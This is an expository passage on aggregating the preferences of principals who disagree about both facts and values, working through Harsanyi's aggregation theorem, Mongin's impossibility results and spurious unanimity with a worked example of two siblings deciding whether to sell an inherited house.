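# Aggregating principals who disagree about facts as well as about values

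## Beliefs, utilities and the Pareto principle

Preference aggregation under uncertainty is the problem of forming a single ranking of options on behalf of several people when nobody knows for certain what each option will lead to. It belongs to social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how to combine individual preferences into a group preference, and it uses decision theory's account of individual choice. The *principals* are the people someone decides for, and the *aggregator* is whoever forms the group's preference or acts on it. The aggregator could be a trustee, a government planner, the imaginary social observer in an economist's argument, or an AI system working for several users at once.

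Principals may want different things, and they may also expect different things to happen. Much ordinary disagreement is about what will happen. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) remark in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to achieve them.

The classical theory of social welfare mostly left out uncertainty. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics assume consumers and producers are certain of what they trade and agree about it. On the natural reading, Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem about combining rankings assumes the same. John Harsanyi, by contrast, made chance central to his work on welfare in the 1950s. His aggregation theorem, the main positive result in the field, depends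 on an easily overlooked assumption about beliefs.

### Two siblings and a house

Ruth and Tom inherit a house and have to decide together whether to sell it now or keep it for five years. The city may open a railway station nearby in that time. If it does, the house will be worth far more; if it doesn't, five years of repairs will have cost them most of what they could get for it today. Ruth can wait for her money, but Tom wants his share now to open a bakery, so a sale today is worth more to him than to her. They also draw different conclusions from the news. Ruth thinks the station has a 60% chance of opening, and Tom thinks it has a 30% chance.

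Decision theorists describe a case like this with five terms.

- A *state* is one complete way the uncertain facts might turn out. Here there are two, "station" and "no station".
- An *outcome* is what the principals end up with, such as a valuable house in five years, or cash today.
- An *act* is an option that yields a possibly different outcome in each state. Formally it is a function $a$ from states to outcomes, so that $a(s)$ is the outcome of act $a$ in state $s$.
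- A *belief* is a probability distribution $p$ over the states.
- A *utility function* $u$ assigns each outcome a number for how much the person values it.

Suppose the siblings' utilities are these:

| Act | If the station opens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Ruth 10, Tom 10 | Ruth 0, Tom 0 |
| Sell | Ruth 4, Tom 7 | Ruth 4, Tom 7 |

The *subjective expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the person's own beliefs:

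$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a(s)).$$

For Ruth, keeping the house has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Selling gives her 4 whatever happens, so she prefers to keep it. For Tom, keeping the house has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. Selling gives him 7, so he prefers to sell.

Ruth would keep the house if the probability of a station were above 40%, and Tom only if it were above 70%. If Ruth adopted Tom's estimate of 30%, she would also want to sell, and the quarrel would be over. If Tom adopted Ruth's estimate of 60%, he would still want to sell, and they would disagree only because their aims differ. Whether the factual disagreement matters therefore depends on which sibling is right, and someone who knew only that Ruth wants to keep the house and Tom wants to sell it could not tell how much of the quarrel is about facts.

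Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the standard way to assign utilities. A good outcome and a bad one set the ends of the scale, and the utility of an outcome between them is determined by which gamble between those two the person finds exactly as attractive. Ruth's utility of 4 for cash today means that she is indifferent between the cash and a gamble with a 40% chance of the valuable house and a 60% chance of the run-down one. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so multiplying all of Ruth's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant does not change how she ranks acts.

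Beliefs, too, leave a trace in choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if someone's preferences over acts satisfy seven axioms, the person ranks acts as if by subjective expected utility, with exactly one probability distribution and with one utility function up to the choice of zero and unit. Nobody has to do sums in their head for this to hold. But the uniqueness matters a good deal for what follows, because it is what entitles a theorist to speak of *the* belief behind a person's preferences, as something separate from *the* utility function. (There is a complication for cases where an outcome is worth more in one state than in another. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, sets it aside, and the house example does too: cash is worth the same to Tom whether or not trains run past the house.)

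### What unanimity is supposed to settle

Most theories of aggregation start from the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. It requires the aggregator to go along with the principals wherever they all agree. Theorists use several versions of it.

- *Weak Pareto*: if every principal strictly prefers act $a$ to act $b$, the aggregator strictly prefers $a$ to $b$.
- *Pareto indifference*: if every principal is indifferent between $a$ and $b$, so is the aggregator.
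- *Strong Pareto*: Pareto indifference holds, and in addition, if at least one principal strictly prefers $a$ to $b$ while each of the others either shares that preference or is indifferent, the aggregator strictly prefers $a$.

These versions of the Pareto principle permit different aggregators. An aggregator who copies Ruth's preferences satisfies weak Pareto while ignoring Tom, because Ruth prefers whatever both siblings prefer. Strong Pareto rules this aggregator out if there is a pair of acts between which Ruth is indifferent and Tom is not. Pareto indifference alone would even allow an aggregator to reverse a ranking on which both siblings agree.

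None of the three versions applies to keeping versus selling, since Ruth and Tom disagree. A third option is to sell through an agent who gets the same price but charges twice the fee. Both siblings rank this below the ordinary sale, so weak Pareto requires the aggregator to do the same. It is hard to imagine anyone objecting. The more expensive agent is worse in every state, so the station doesn't affect the ranking.

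Mongin separates the Pareto principle, which concerns what people prefer, from two related ideas that lend it much of their appeal. The first is democratic sovereignty, which concerns what people decide. A candidate can win every vote even though some voters preferred a rival and voted tactically, so a unanimous decision does not always reflect a unanimous preference. The second is the idea of doing whatever makes everyone better off. A smoker may prefer to go on smoking although stopping would, on the whole, be better for him, so satisfying everyone's preferences does not always improve everyone's welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, following the philosopher John Broome, state their Pareto principle in terms of what is good for each person. From here on, "the Pareto principle" refers to the economists' version, which is about preferences.

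### Before the fact and after it

A preference over acts mixes a person's aims with a person's predictions, and so it matters at what point one consults it.

Judging *ex ante*, or beforehand, each principal ranks the acts by subjective expected utility, using his or her own beliefs. Under the *ex ante Pareto principle*, if every principal prefers one act to another in this ranking, the group must prefer it too. Ruth's figures of 6 and 4 and Tom's figures of 3 and 7 are all ex ante.

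Principals judge *ex post* when they rank the outcomes after learning which state has come about. The siblings disagree ex ante, but ex post they agree in each state. Both rank keeping above selling if the station opens (10 against 4 for Ruth, 10 against 7 for Tom), and selling above keeping if it doesn't.

That unanimity doesn't settle what to do today, because the siblings agree on keeping the house if the station opens and on selling it if not. To weigh the two states, the aggregator in the *ex post approach* takes utilities from the principals and supplies a single belief $q$, here the probability that the station opens, to evaluate every act. If the aggregator adds up the siblings' utilities, keeping is worth 20 if the station opens and 0 if not, and selling is worth 11 either way. With $q$ at 50%, keeping has an expected value of 10, so the aggregator sells, but at 60% that value rises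 to 12 and the aggregator keeps the house.

The ex ante principle has the advantage of deferring to the principals' own assessments of their situation, including their predictions. The ex post approach gives the group one coherent view of the world, but some principals, perhaps all, will find the group acting on a probability they reject. When the principals and the aggregator all share the same belief, nobody has to choose between the two approaches. When beliefs differ, relying on the aggregator's belief can lead to rejecting an act that every principal prefers, since people can favour the same act for opposite reasons. Mongin and Pivato explain the contrast using the economists' distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under *risk*, as at a roulette table, everyone can know the probabilities, and one can endorse both criteria. Under *uncertainty*, as in a bet on a horse race, people bring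 their own probabilities, and one generally cannot endorse both.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's result is about risk. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, built on the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which the objects of choice are lotteries: lists of outcomes with a probability already attached to each. In the form that Mongin and Pivato give it, the theorem has three premises. Each principal ranks lotteries by expected utility. The aggregator does so too. And the aggregator's preferences respect the Pareto principle. Then there are weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a constant $b$ such that, for every lottery $L$,

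$$U_{group}(L) = w_1 U_1(L) + \dots + w_n U_n(L) + b.$$

The group's utility has to be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Harsanyi's original premise was only Pareto indifference, which allows the weights to have any sign. For example, an aggregator who gave Tom's utility a negative weight would still be indifferent whenever both siblings were. With strong Pareto, one can choose weights that are all positive.

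It is surprising that such weak assumptions force a group to add its members' utilities, rather than multiply them or look only at the worse-off person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that shows why. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is $a$, and Bob's for a strawberry is $s$. The group's utility is 1 if both get a banana and 0 if both get a coconut. The proof has to find the group's utility $x$ for the outcome "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob".

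Consider two lotteries decided by a fair coin. In the together lottery, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the split lottery, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Both lotteries give Ann a 50% chance of an apple and Bob a 50% chance of a strawberry, so each of them is indifferent. By Pareto indifference, the group must be indifferent too. Since the group maximises expected utility, half of $x$ must equal half the utility of "apple, coconut" plus half the utility of "coconut, strawberry", so $x$ is the sum of those two utilities.

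It remains to find those two numbers. While Bob holds a coconut regardless, only Ann has a stake, so the group has to rank things as she does. To her, an apple is as good as a chance $a$ of a banana and a coconut otherwise. If $w$ is the group's utility for "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob", then "apple, coconut" has utility $aw$. The same reasoning for Bob, with $v$ for "coconut for Ann, banana for Bob", gives $sv$. Hence

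$$x = aw + sv.$$

With $a$ = 0.8, $s$ = 0.6 and both weights at 0.5, the group's utility for the apple and the strawberry is 0.7.

The proof assumes that either Ann or Bob can be given any fruit, regardless of what the other gets. Ruth's and Tom's outcomes can't be combined this freely, because they have one house between them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that other proofs don't need the assumption, but their algebra is less intuitive and the weights may no longer be unique.

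The argument does not fix the weights $w$ and $v$. Suppose Ruth and Tom both came to think the station as likely as not. Keeping would be worth 5 to each of them, so Ruth would still want to keep (5 against 4) and Tom to sell (5 against 7). With equal weights, selling wins, 11 to 10. If Ruth's utility counts three times as much as Tom's, keeping wins, 20 to 19. Both aggregators satisfy every premise of the theorem, so the weights have to come from outside it. The economist Amartya Sen began a long dispute, which does not affect the algebra, over whether the sum should be called utilitarian, because utilities of this kind record attitudes to risk and need not measure welfare.

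The most important assumption here is that Ann, Bob and the aggregator all believe the coin is fair. If Bob instead suspects that it lands heads 60% of the time, he prefers the together lottery, which gives him his strawberry on heads, to the split lottery, which gives it to him on tails. Pareto indifference then no longer applies, so the step that produced the plus sign fails. Gilboa and colleagues point out more generally that Harsanyi's framework assumes people agree on the probabilities of any given lottery, and so differ in their preferences but not in their beliefs.

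One can see the same thing in the formula for two people who share a belief $p$. The weighted sum of their expected utilities is

$$w_1\sum_s p(s)\,u_1(a(s)) + w_2\sum_s p(s)\,u_2(a(s)) = \sum_s p(s)\,\big[w_1 u_1(a(s)) + w_2 u_2(a(s))\big].$$

The left side adds up the principals' expected utilities, ex ante. On the right side, an aggregator adds their utilities in each state and then applies one belief to the total, ex post. The two sides are equal because $p(s)$ is a common factor. Ruth and Tom have no common factor, since in the state where the station opens her utility is multiplied by 0.6 and his by 0.3, and there is no objective probability, as there would be with a roulette wheel, for them both to adopt. Mongin's impossibility theorem of 1995 gave a largely negative answer to whether a different choice of weights, or of a belief for the aggregator, could solve this problem.

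## Why beliefs and utilities cannot be aggregated together

The sum for Ruth and Tom has no common factor to pull out, but an aggregator could still weight the siblings unequally, choose a probability between 30% and 60%, or let that probability depend on what they want. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that no such method works outside some special cases. Otherwise, an aggregator that has its own belief and utility function and respects the siblings' unanimous preferences must copy both the belief and the utility function of one sibling.

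### Mongin's theorem

The theorem assumes that every principal satisfies Savage's axioms and so has a belief $p_i$ and a utility function $u_i$. The axioms also make each belief *nonatomic*, which means that any event with positive probability can be split into two events that each have positive probability. The aggregator must satisfy the same axioms, which give it a belief $p_0$ and a utility function $u_0$, and must obey one version of the ex ante Pareto principle.

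From these conditions Mongin first derives that $u_0$ is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, plus a constant, and that $p_0$ is a weighted sum of their beliefs. The same aggregator has to satisfy both results at once, which leaves it almost no freedom, even though each result seems harmless on its own.

Mongin describes what remains in terms of dictators. A *probability dictator* is a principal whose belief is also the aggregator's, so that $p_0 = p_i$. A *utility dictator* is a principal whose utility function is also the aggregator's, up to the choice of zero and unit. An *overall dictator* is both. The term does not imply that the principal has any power over the others.

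The theorem also needs a measure of how much the principals differ. Utility functions are *affinely independent* if no weighted sum of them is constant across all outcomes, except when every weight is zero. Mongin gives a more intuitive test in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* (1998): for each principal, there must be two lotteries that this principal ranks strictly and everyone else finds equally good. The siblings meet this condition. Tom is indifferent between the cash and a 70% chance of the valuable house (with the run-down house otherwise), while Ruth prefers the gamble, with an expected utility of 7 against 4 for the cash. Ruth is indifferent between the cash and a 40% chance of the valuable house, while Tom prefers the cash, 7 to 4. The corresponding condition for beliefs is *linear independence*, which means that nobody's belief is a weighted sum of the others'. For two people,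 this means only that their beliefs differ.

The theorem then gives these results:

| Version of Pareto | If the beliefs are independent | If the utilities are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Someone is a utility dictator, or the aggregator's utility is the exact reverse of someone's | Someone is a probability dictator |
| Weak Pareto | Someone is a utility dictator | Someone is a probability dictator |
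| Strong Pareto | No aggregator exists unless all the utilities are the same | No aggregator exists unless all the beliefs are the same |

For weak and strong Pareto, Mongin also assumes a minimum of agreement, meaning that there are two outcomes everyone ranks the same way, such as the valuable house and the run-down one.

Independent *beliefs* produce a dictator over *utilities*, and independent utilities produce a dictator over beliefs. If both kinds of independence hold, one person dictates everything. For two people, these conditions require only that their beliefs differ and that their utilities are neither the same nor exact opposites. Weak Pareto then permits only two aggregators for the siblings, a copy of Ruth and a copy of Tom, and strong Pareto permits neither.

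Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures that form the group's beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and the group's values from its members' values alone. They required that the group adopt any belief all its members share and that the procedure guarantee Pareto optimality. They showed that a procedure can meet both requirements only if one member dictates the group's beliefs.

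Mongin's theorem does not require beliefs and utilities to be aggregated separately. The aggregator may arrive at $p_0$ and $u_0$ in any way, including by looking at what people want before deciding whom to believe, and the impossibility remains. The theorem also concerns a single fixed set of principals, so it does not depend on how a procedure would treat other groups with other preferences. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish had proved the two-person case in 1989, in a simpler framework than Savage's. Mongin extended it to any number of people and identified the independence conditions, which two-person examples obscure.

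### The proof, with the siblings' numbers

A finite version of the proof needs only school algebra. It uses a framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, in which there are finitely many states and an act may yield a lottery with known odds in any state. Mongin proved the theorem again in this setting in a 1998 paper, and the argument below is his, reduced to two people.

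We set everyone's utility for the run-down house, including the aggregator's, to zero. $EU_1$, $EU_2$ and $EU_0$ are the expected utilities of Ruth, Tom and the aggregator.

Suppose two acts have the same expected utility for Ruth and also the same for Tom. By Pareto indifference they have the same for the aggregator, so the aggregator's figure for an act depends only on Ruth's figure and Tom's. Tossing a fair coin between two acts averages all three figures, and this forces the dependence to be linear. There are therefore weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ such that, for every act $a$,

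$$EU_0(a) = w_1 EU_1(a) + w_2 EU_2(a).$$

This is Harsanyi's formula, applied to acts. The constant has dropped out because the run-down house is worth zero to everybody.

Now take the act that yields some outcome $c$ in state $s$ and the run-down house in every other state. Only one term of each expected utility survives:

$$p_0(s)\,u_0(c) = w_1\,p_1(s)\,u_1(c) + w_2\,p_2(s)\,u_2(c). \qquad (1)$$

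Add these equations up over all the states. Each person's probabilities sum to one, so

$$u_0(c) = w_1\,u_1(c) + w_2\,u_2(c). \qquad (2)$$

Multiply (2) by $p_0(s)$ and subtract (1):

$$w_1\,[p_0(s) - p_1(s)]\,u_1(c) + w_2\,[p_0(s) - p_2(s)]\,u_2(c) = 0.$$

This holds for every outcome $c$. With the state held fixed, the left side is a weighted sum of Ruth's and Tom's utility functions that never moves from zero. If the two functions are independent, both coefficients must be zero. So if Ruth's weight is not zero, the aggregator's belief equals hers in every state, and if Tom's weight is not zero, it equals his. Their beliefs differ, so one of the weights is zero. If it is Tom's, then $p_0 = p_1$ and $u_0 = w_1 u_1$, and Ruth is an overall dictator. (Weak Pareto rules out a negative $w_1$, which would reverse Ruth's utilities.)

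Equal weights of 1 show what goes wrong when one tries to count both siblings. The valuable house is worth 10 to each of them, so equation (2) gives it a value of 20 for the aggregator, and the cash gets 4 + 7 = 11. For the state in which the station opens, equation (1) applied to the house reads

$$p_0 \times 20 = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 10 = 9,$$

so the aggregator must think the station has a 45% chance. Applied to the cash, the same equation reads

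$$p_0 \times 11 = 0.6 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 7 = 4.5,$$

so the aggregator must think it has a 41% chance. In each case the aggregator's probability is an average of the siblings' probabilities, weighted by how much each sibling has at stake. With the house they have the same at stake. With the cash Tom has more, and the average moves towards him. Nobody can hold a belief about a railway station that changes with the prize on offer.

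Unequal weights do not help. If one sets the two implied probabilities equal to each other for arbitrary $w_1$ and $w_2$ and multiplies out, nearly everything cancels, and what is left is

$$(0.6 - 0.3)\,(7 - 4)\,w_1 w_2 = 0.$$

The factor 0.6 − 0.3 is the siblings' disagreement about the station, and 7 − 4 is their disagreement about the cash. The product is zero only if they agree about the station, they agree about the cash, or one of them has zero weight.

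Any disagreement is therefore enough, even 51% against 50%, but a small disagreement does less damage than a large one. Suppose Ruth believes 51% and Tom 50%, and, despite the theorem, an aggregator adds their utilities and uses 50.5%. It will sometimes overrule a preference that both siblings share. The formulas above imply that this can happen only when the preference is faint. The two siblings' margins must add up to 0.2 or less, in points of expected utility, where the house is worth 10 to each. At 60% and 30%, with the aggregator at 45%, the same bound is 6, which is large enough to matter.

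One might also object to the acts that the proof relies on. One of them yields cash if the station opens and a run-down house if it doesn't, which nobody has offered the siblings. If their only options were to keep the house, to sell it, or to sell through the agent with the double fee, an aggregator that added their utilities and used a probability of 45% would never overrule them. The theorem, like Savage's own theory, requires the aggregator to rank every function from states to outcomes, however unrealistic. This requirement is reasonable for a trustee or a planner who will face choices nobody can list in advance, but harder to justify for someone who only has to dispose of one house.

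### Agreement and coincidence

The cancelled equation shows two ways to avoid the problem. If the siblings agree about the station, the aggregator adopts their common belief and adds their utilities with any weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If they instead both value the cash at 4, the house and the cash imply the same probability (45% with equal weights), and the aggregator's belief is a weighted average of the siblings' beliefs.

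There is a stranger case. Suppose Tom wants exactly the opposite of what Ruth wants, so that $u_2 = -u_1$. The two functions are not independent, because their sum is constant. Give Ruth a weight of 1 and Tom a weight of 0.2. Then the aggregator has Ruth's utilities, scaled down to 0.8 of their size, and its probability for the station is

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.3}{0.8} = 67.5\%,$$

which is higher than either sibling's. Both weights are positive, so this aggregator satisfies strong Pareto. The minimum-agreement assumption excludes the case from the table, since Ruth and Tom would not rank any two outcomes the same way. Still, it is a warning against thinking of Pareto aggregation as finding a middle way between opinions.

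With three or more people a third way out opens. Their utilities can all be different and nevertheless dependent, if one person's utility is a weighted sum of the others'. Mongin's abstract notes that non-dictatorial solutions may then exist. Here is a small one. The siblings' aunt cares about each outcome exactly as much as Ruth and Tom do together, so $u_3 = u_1 + u_2$, and she thinks the station has a 90% chance. Substituting her utility into the three-person version of equation (1) and matching the coefficients of $u_1$ and $u_2$ gives

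$$p_0 = \frac{w_1 p_1 + w_3 p_3}{w_1 + w_3} = \frac{w_2 p_2 + w_3 p_3}{w_2 + w_3}.$$

Weights of 4 for Ruth, 1 for Tom and 2 for the aunt solve this. The first fraction is (2.4 + 1.8)/6 and the second is (0.3 + 1.8)/3, and both equal 70%. The aggregator's probability is therefore 70% and its utility is $6u_1 + 3u_2$, and none of the three people has either. All the weights are positive, so strong Pareto holds.

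This doesn't always work, though. The two fractions place the aggregator's belief strictly between Ruth's and the aunt's, and also strictly between Tom's and the aunt's. With the aunt at 90%, those ranges overlap. If she had said 45%, the ranges would be 45% to 60% and 30% to 45%, which don't overlap, so no positive weights would work.

The numbers of people and outcomes determine how seriously to take dependence as an escape. Three people can't have affinely independent utilities over only three outcomes, and they can't have linearly independent beliefs over only two states, so Mongin requires at least as many states as people for the results about beliefs. If states and outcomes are plentiful, dependence is a coincidence that the slightest change in one person's tastes would destroy. If a planner describes a whole population with a handful of outcomes, dependence is unavoidable, but the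 aunt's case shows that a compromise may still not exist. Mongin concedes that with more than two people, the independence conditions become technical and hard to interpret.

### Letting utility depend on the state

All of this assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state, which is often false. The standard counterexample is life insurance, where the states are "the agent lives" and "the agent dies", and money is not worth the same in both. Mongin's 1998 paper examines whether the theorem still holds without this assumption. The motivating case is an insurer who is considering a new policy and consults a panel of experts, but doesn't know how to extract probabilities from them. The insurer can only ask which version of the policy each expert prefers and build a ranking from the answers.

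The impossibility disappears if one drops the assumption completely. The aggregator can then rank acts by $EU_1 + EU_2$. This rule always works and satisfies every version of the Pareto principle, and Mongin shows that it is the only solution, up to the choice of weights.

To see what it costs, look at how this aggregator values outcomes in each state, using the left-hand sums from equation (1):

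| Outcome | Value if the station opens | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable house | 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 9 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 11 |
| Cash | 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.5 | 0.4 × 4 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.5 |

Someone offers to replace the cash with a 55% chance of the valuable house, but only in one state. If that state is "station", the aggregator accepts, since 55% of 9 is 4.95, more than 4.5. If it is "no station", the aggregator refuses, since 55% of 11 is 6.05, less than 6.5. Ruth would accept in both states and Tom would refuse in both. So the aggregator's attitude to risk depends on whether a railway station opens, although neither sibling's does. This happens because the aggregator multiplies Ruth's utility by 0.6 and Tom's by 0.3 in "station", the state Ruth thinks likely, but by 0.4 and 0.7 in "no station".

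The table also does not determine a view about the station, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants the aggregator to have one. Each figure is a probability multiplied by a utility. One can read the 9 and the 4.5 as a probability of 45% times utilities of 20 and 10, or as a probability of 50% times utilities of 18 and 9, and adjust the other column to match. Every reading gives the same ranking of acts. Mongin concludes that Bayesianism, the doctrine that a rational agent has a definite subjective probability, vanishes together with the paradox.

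Some intermediate theories let utility vary with the state and still identify a person's probabilities. Mongin picks one by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind from 1983. It supplements the person's actual preferences with hypothetical ones, which are how the person would rank the same acts given probabilities that the theorist stipulates. Because those probabilities are known, the hypothetical preferences reveal the person's utilities in each state. The actual preferences, combined with those utilities, then reveal the person's actual probabilities. Mongin has doubts about the method, because people may find no meaning in the preferences they would have if they believed something they don't, but the alternatives seemed no better.

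Within this theory, much of the impossibility returns, state by state. Mongin assumes that the aggregator respects unanimity in both the actual and the hypothetical preferences. For two people, weak Pareto then implies that in any given state, either the aggregator's probability equals one person's, or the utility functions of both people and the aggregator coincide. Under strong Pareto, either all three probabilities coincide in that state or all three utility functions do. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, had already reached much the same conclusion for two people. They found that even when utilities may vary with the state, a compromise that is both Bayesian and Paretian exists only under very restrictive conditions.

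For larger groups, the result applies only within sets of states where the principals' utilities are affinely independent in every state. Within any such set, the aggregator's relative probabilities must match those of a single principal, but outside it they may be quite different. Mongin uses two people on holiday to illustrate how independence can hold in one state and fail in another. In good weather, the adventurous one prefers rock-climbing to canoeing but is indifferent between a picnic and a swim, while the quiet one has a preference between a picnic and a swim but is indifferent between rock-climbing and canoeing. In bad weather, both are indifferent among all four, so the theorem constrains the aggregator only in good weather.

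Mongin also constructs a case in which three experts reach a fair compromise. There are three states, and each expert rules out a different one and thinks the other two equally likely. The aggregator gives each state a probability of one third, and its utilities differ from every expert's. This works because in every state one expert's utility is a weighted combination of the others', the same kind of coincidence that the siblings needed their aunt for. Mongin concludes that state-dependent utility neither restores the original paradox nor removes it, and that we cannot rely on it as a way out.

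### Must the aggregator maximise expected utility?

An aggregator that adds the principals' expected utilities is not obviously irrational. It ranks all acts, its rankings are transitive, and it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for mixing lotteries. It violates one of Anscombe and Aumann's axioms, which requires preferences over outcomes to be the same in every state. The impossibility therefore depends on requiring the aggregator to satisfy all the axioms that the principals satisfy, and one can question that requirement.

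Most writers treat that standard as a requirement of rationality and give up the Pareto principle instead. Mongin objects that even if the siblings ought to maximise expected utility, it takes a further argument to show that whoever decides for them ought to do so as well. The 1998 paper offers one, with some hesitation. The aggregator in the experts' problem is the insurer, who is a person with a decision to make rather than a collective entity, so the usual standards for individual choice apply. I think the argument also holds for trustees and planners, but it has less force for a voting rule or a contract, which has no beliefs to keep consistent.

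Relaxing the standard a little does not help much. In 2004, Gilboa and colleagues already cited impossibility results for more general classes of preferences. Zuber showed in 2016 that the conflict with the Pareto principle largely persists even if the aggregator satisfies only a much weaker version of the mixing axiom. The most recent result of this kind, in Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), allows both the principals and the aggregator to be unsure of their own probabilities.

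In a model by Truman Bewley, a person has a set of probability distributions and prefers one act to another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set. If neither act does, the person has no preference between them. Suppose Ruth takes seriously any probability from 40% to 70% for the station, and Tom any from 20% to 50%. An aggregator can count both of them by adding their utilities and using 45%, which lies in both ranges. If each sibling prefers an act under every probability in their own range, both prefer it at 45%, and so does the aggregator. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon proved in 2016 that the aggregator's set of distributions must lie inside the set of every principal with a positive weight. So if the principals' sets have no distribution in common, at least one principal gets a weight of zero.

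That sounds like good news for people whose opinions are vague enough to overlap. Nakamura's theorem takes most of it away. It replaces Bewley's sets, in which a distribution is either in or out, with degrees of plausibility. Each person $i$ attaches a penalty $c_i(p) \geq 0$ to every distribution $p$, with a penalty of zero for the most plausible ones, and weakly prefers act $f$ to act $g$ if

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u_i(f(s)) + c_i(p) \;\geq\; \sum_s p(s)\,u_i(g(s)) \quad \text{for every } p.$$

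The less plausible a distribution is, the more slack the person allows $f$ when comparing the acts under it. Nakamura proves that if the aggregator also has preferences of this type and respects unanimous weak preferences, then its utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with no negative weights, and its penalty for each distribution is at least $w_i c_i(p)$ for every principal $i$. Any distribution the aggregator finds most plausible must therefore be among the most plausible for every principal with a positive weight. If Ruth's single best guess is 60% and Tom's is 59%, one of them must get zero weight, even if both find almost any other figure somewhat plausible.

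The theorem assumes finitely many states and linearly independent utilities, which means that each principal has a pair of outcomes that matters to nobody else. It also assumes that utilities are unbounded. The proof relies on this because a penalty is a fixed number of utility points, which only large enough stakes can outweigh. If stakes are bounded, the proof does not show that a one-point difference between best guesses forces anyone to be excluded.

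The preferences are also rather odd. In one of Nakamura's examples, two people have identical utilities and penalties. Act $g$ is worth 4 to them in one state, where act $f$ is worth 2, and the acts are worth the same in the other state. Both people still count as indifferent, because the slack covers the difference. Preferences of this type can violate transitivity, and Nakamura grants that it is controversial whether a social planner should have them. The defence is that degrees of plausibility require such preferences, since adding either transitivity or the full mixing axiom turns the model back into Bewley's. An aggregator that does satisfy both axioms still faces the same restriction, that every distribution in its set must be among the most plausible for each principal it counts.

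## Agreement that rests on opposite beliefs

Most writers respond to the impossibility theorem by giving up the Pareto principle. That would be easier to accept with an explanation of what is wrong with a preference that everyone shares. Mongin offered one in a 1997 conference paper, which had already influenced the field when *Economics and Philosophy* published it, almost unchanged, in 2016. He objects that people can prefer the same act for reasons that contradict each other, and that the Pareto principle gives their agreement the same weight as any other.

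### The bridge

Mongin imagines a country, L, which is poor but not miserable, with old crafts, simple farming and a peaceful social life. T, the country across the river, has grown rich quickly and damaged its traditions and environment in the process. An international organisation will pay for a bridge as soon as the people of L agree to it.

Everyone in L wants the bridge. One group expects products, people and techniques from T to pour in and destroy the old way of life, which it thinks backward and would be glad to lose. The other group treasures that way of life and believes L is too small to interest T's businessmen, so the bridge will bring a little convenience and change nothing else. At most one of these forecasts is right, and if the second group came to believe the first group's forecast, it would presumably oppose the bridge.

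Mongin thinks this agreement carries no normative weight, and that the organisation should not use it to justify funding the bridge. He calls it *spurious unanimity* because the people agree on which act is better, but only because of conflicting beliefs and conflicting values. Unanimity is genuine when they share the reasons as well. Spurious unanimity does not require anyone in L to be irrational, since each group's preference follows from what it believes and wants. Fleurbaey's (2020) obituary of Mongin, *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

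### Two acts that swap their outcomes

The general form needs one event $E$ and two outcomes, $c$ and $c'$. Act $a$ yields $c$ if $E$ happens and $c'$ if it doesn't. Act $b$ yields them the other way round. For anyone with belief $p$ and utility function $u$,

$$EU(a) - EU(b) = \big(2p(E) - 1\big)\big(u(c) - u(c')\big).$$

The first factor is positive if the person thinks $E$ more likely than not, and the second is positive if the person prefers $c$ to $c'$. People for whom both factors are positive prefer $a$, and so do people for whom both are negative, because the product of two negative factors is positive.

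Ruth and Tom can get into this position too. Suppose the city is about to announce whether it will build the station, and a company offers to take over their house on the day of the announcement. It will pay either cash, worth 4 to Ruth and 7 to Tom as before, or a fixed rent for five years. The rent is worth 6 to Ruth, who can wait, and 5 to Tom, who can't. Contract $a$ pays rent if the station is coming and cash if it isn't. Contract $b$ does the reverse.

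Ruth gives the station a 60% chance, so contract $a$ is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 to her and contract $b$ is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. Tom gives it a 30% chance, so contract $a$ is worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.4 to him and contract $b$ is worth 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.6. Both prefer $a$, Ruth because she expects the station and wants rent, and Tom because he expects no station and wants cash. If they agreed on a probability, they would prefer different contracts, except at exactly 50%, where both would be indifferent.

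The example also works when both beliefs are on the same side of 50%, because one can always choose another event. If Ruth gave the station an 80% chance of opening and Tom gave it 60%, the contracts could depend on whether the station opens *and* a fair ten-number wheel stops at seven or below. Ruth gives that combination a 56% chance and Tom gives it 42%, so they are on opposite sides of 50% again. If their probabilities for the station were 51% and 50%, a hundred-number wheel on which only one number loses would be enough.

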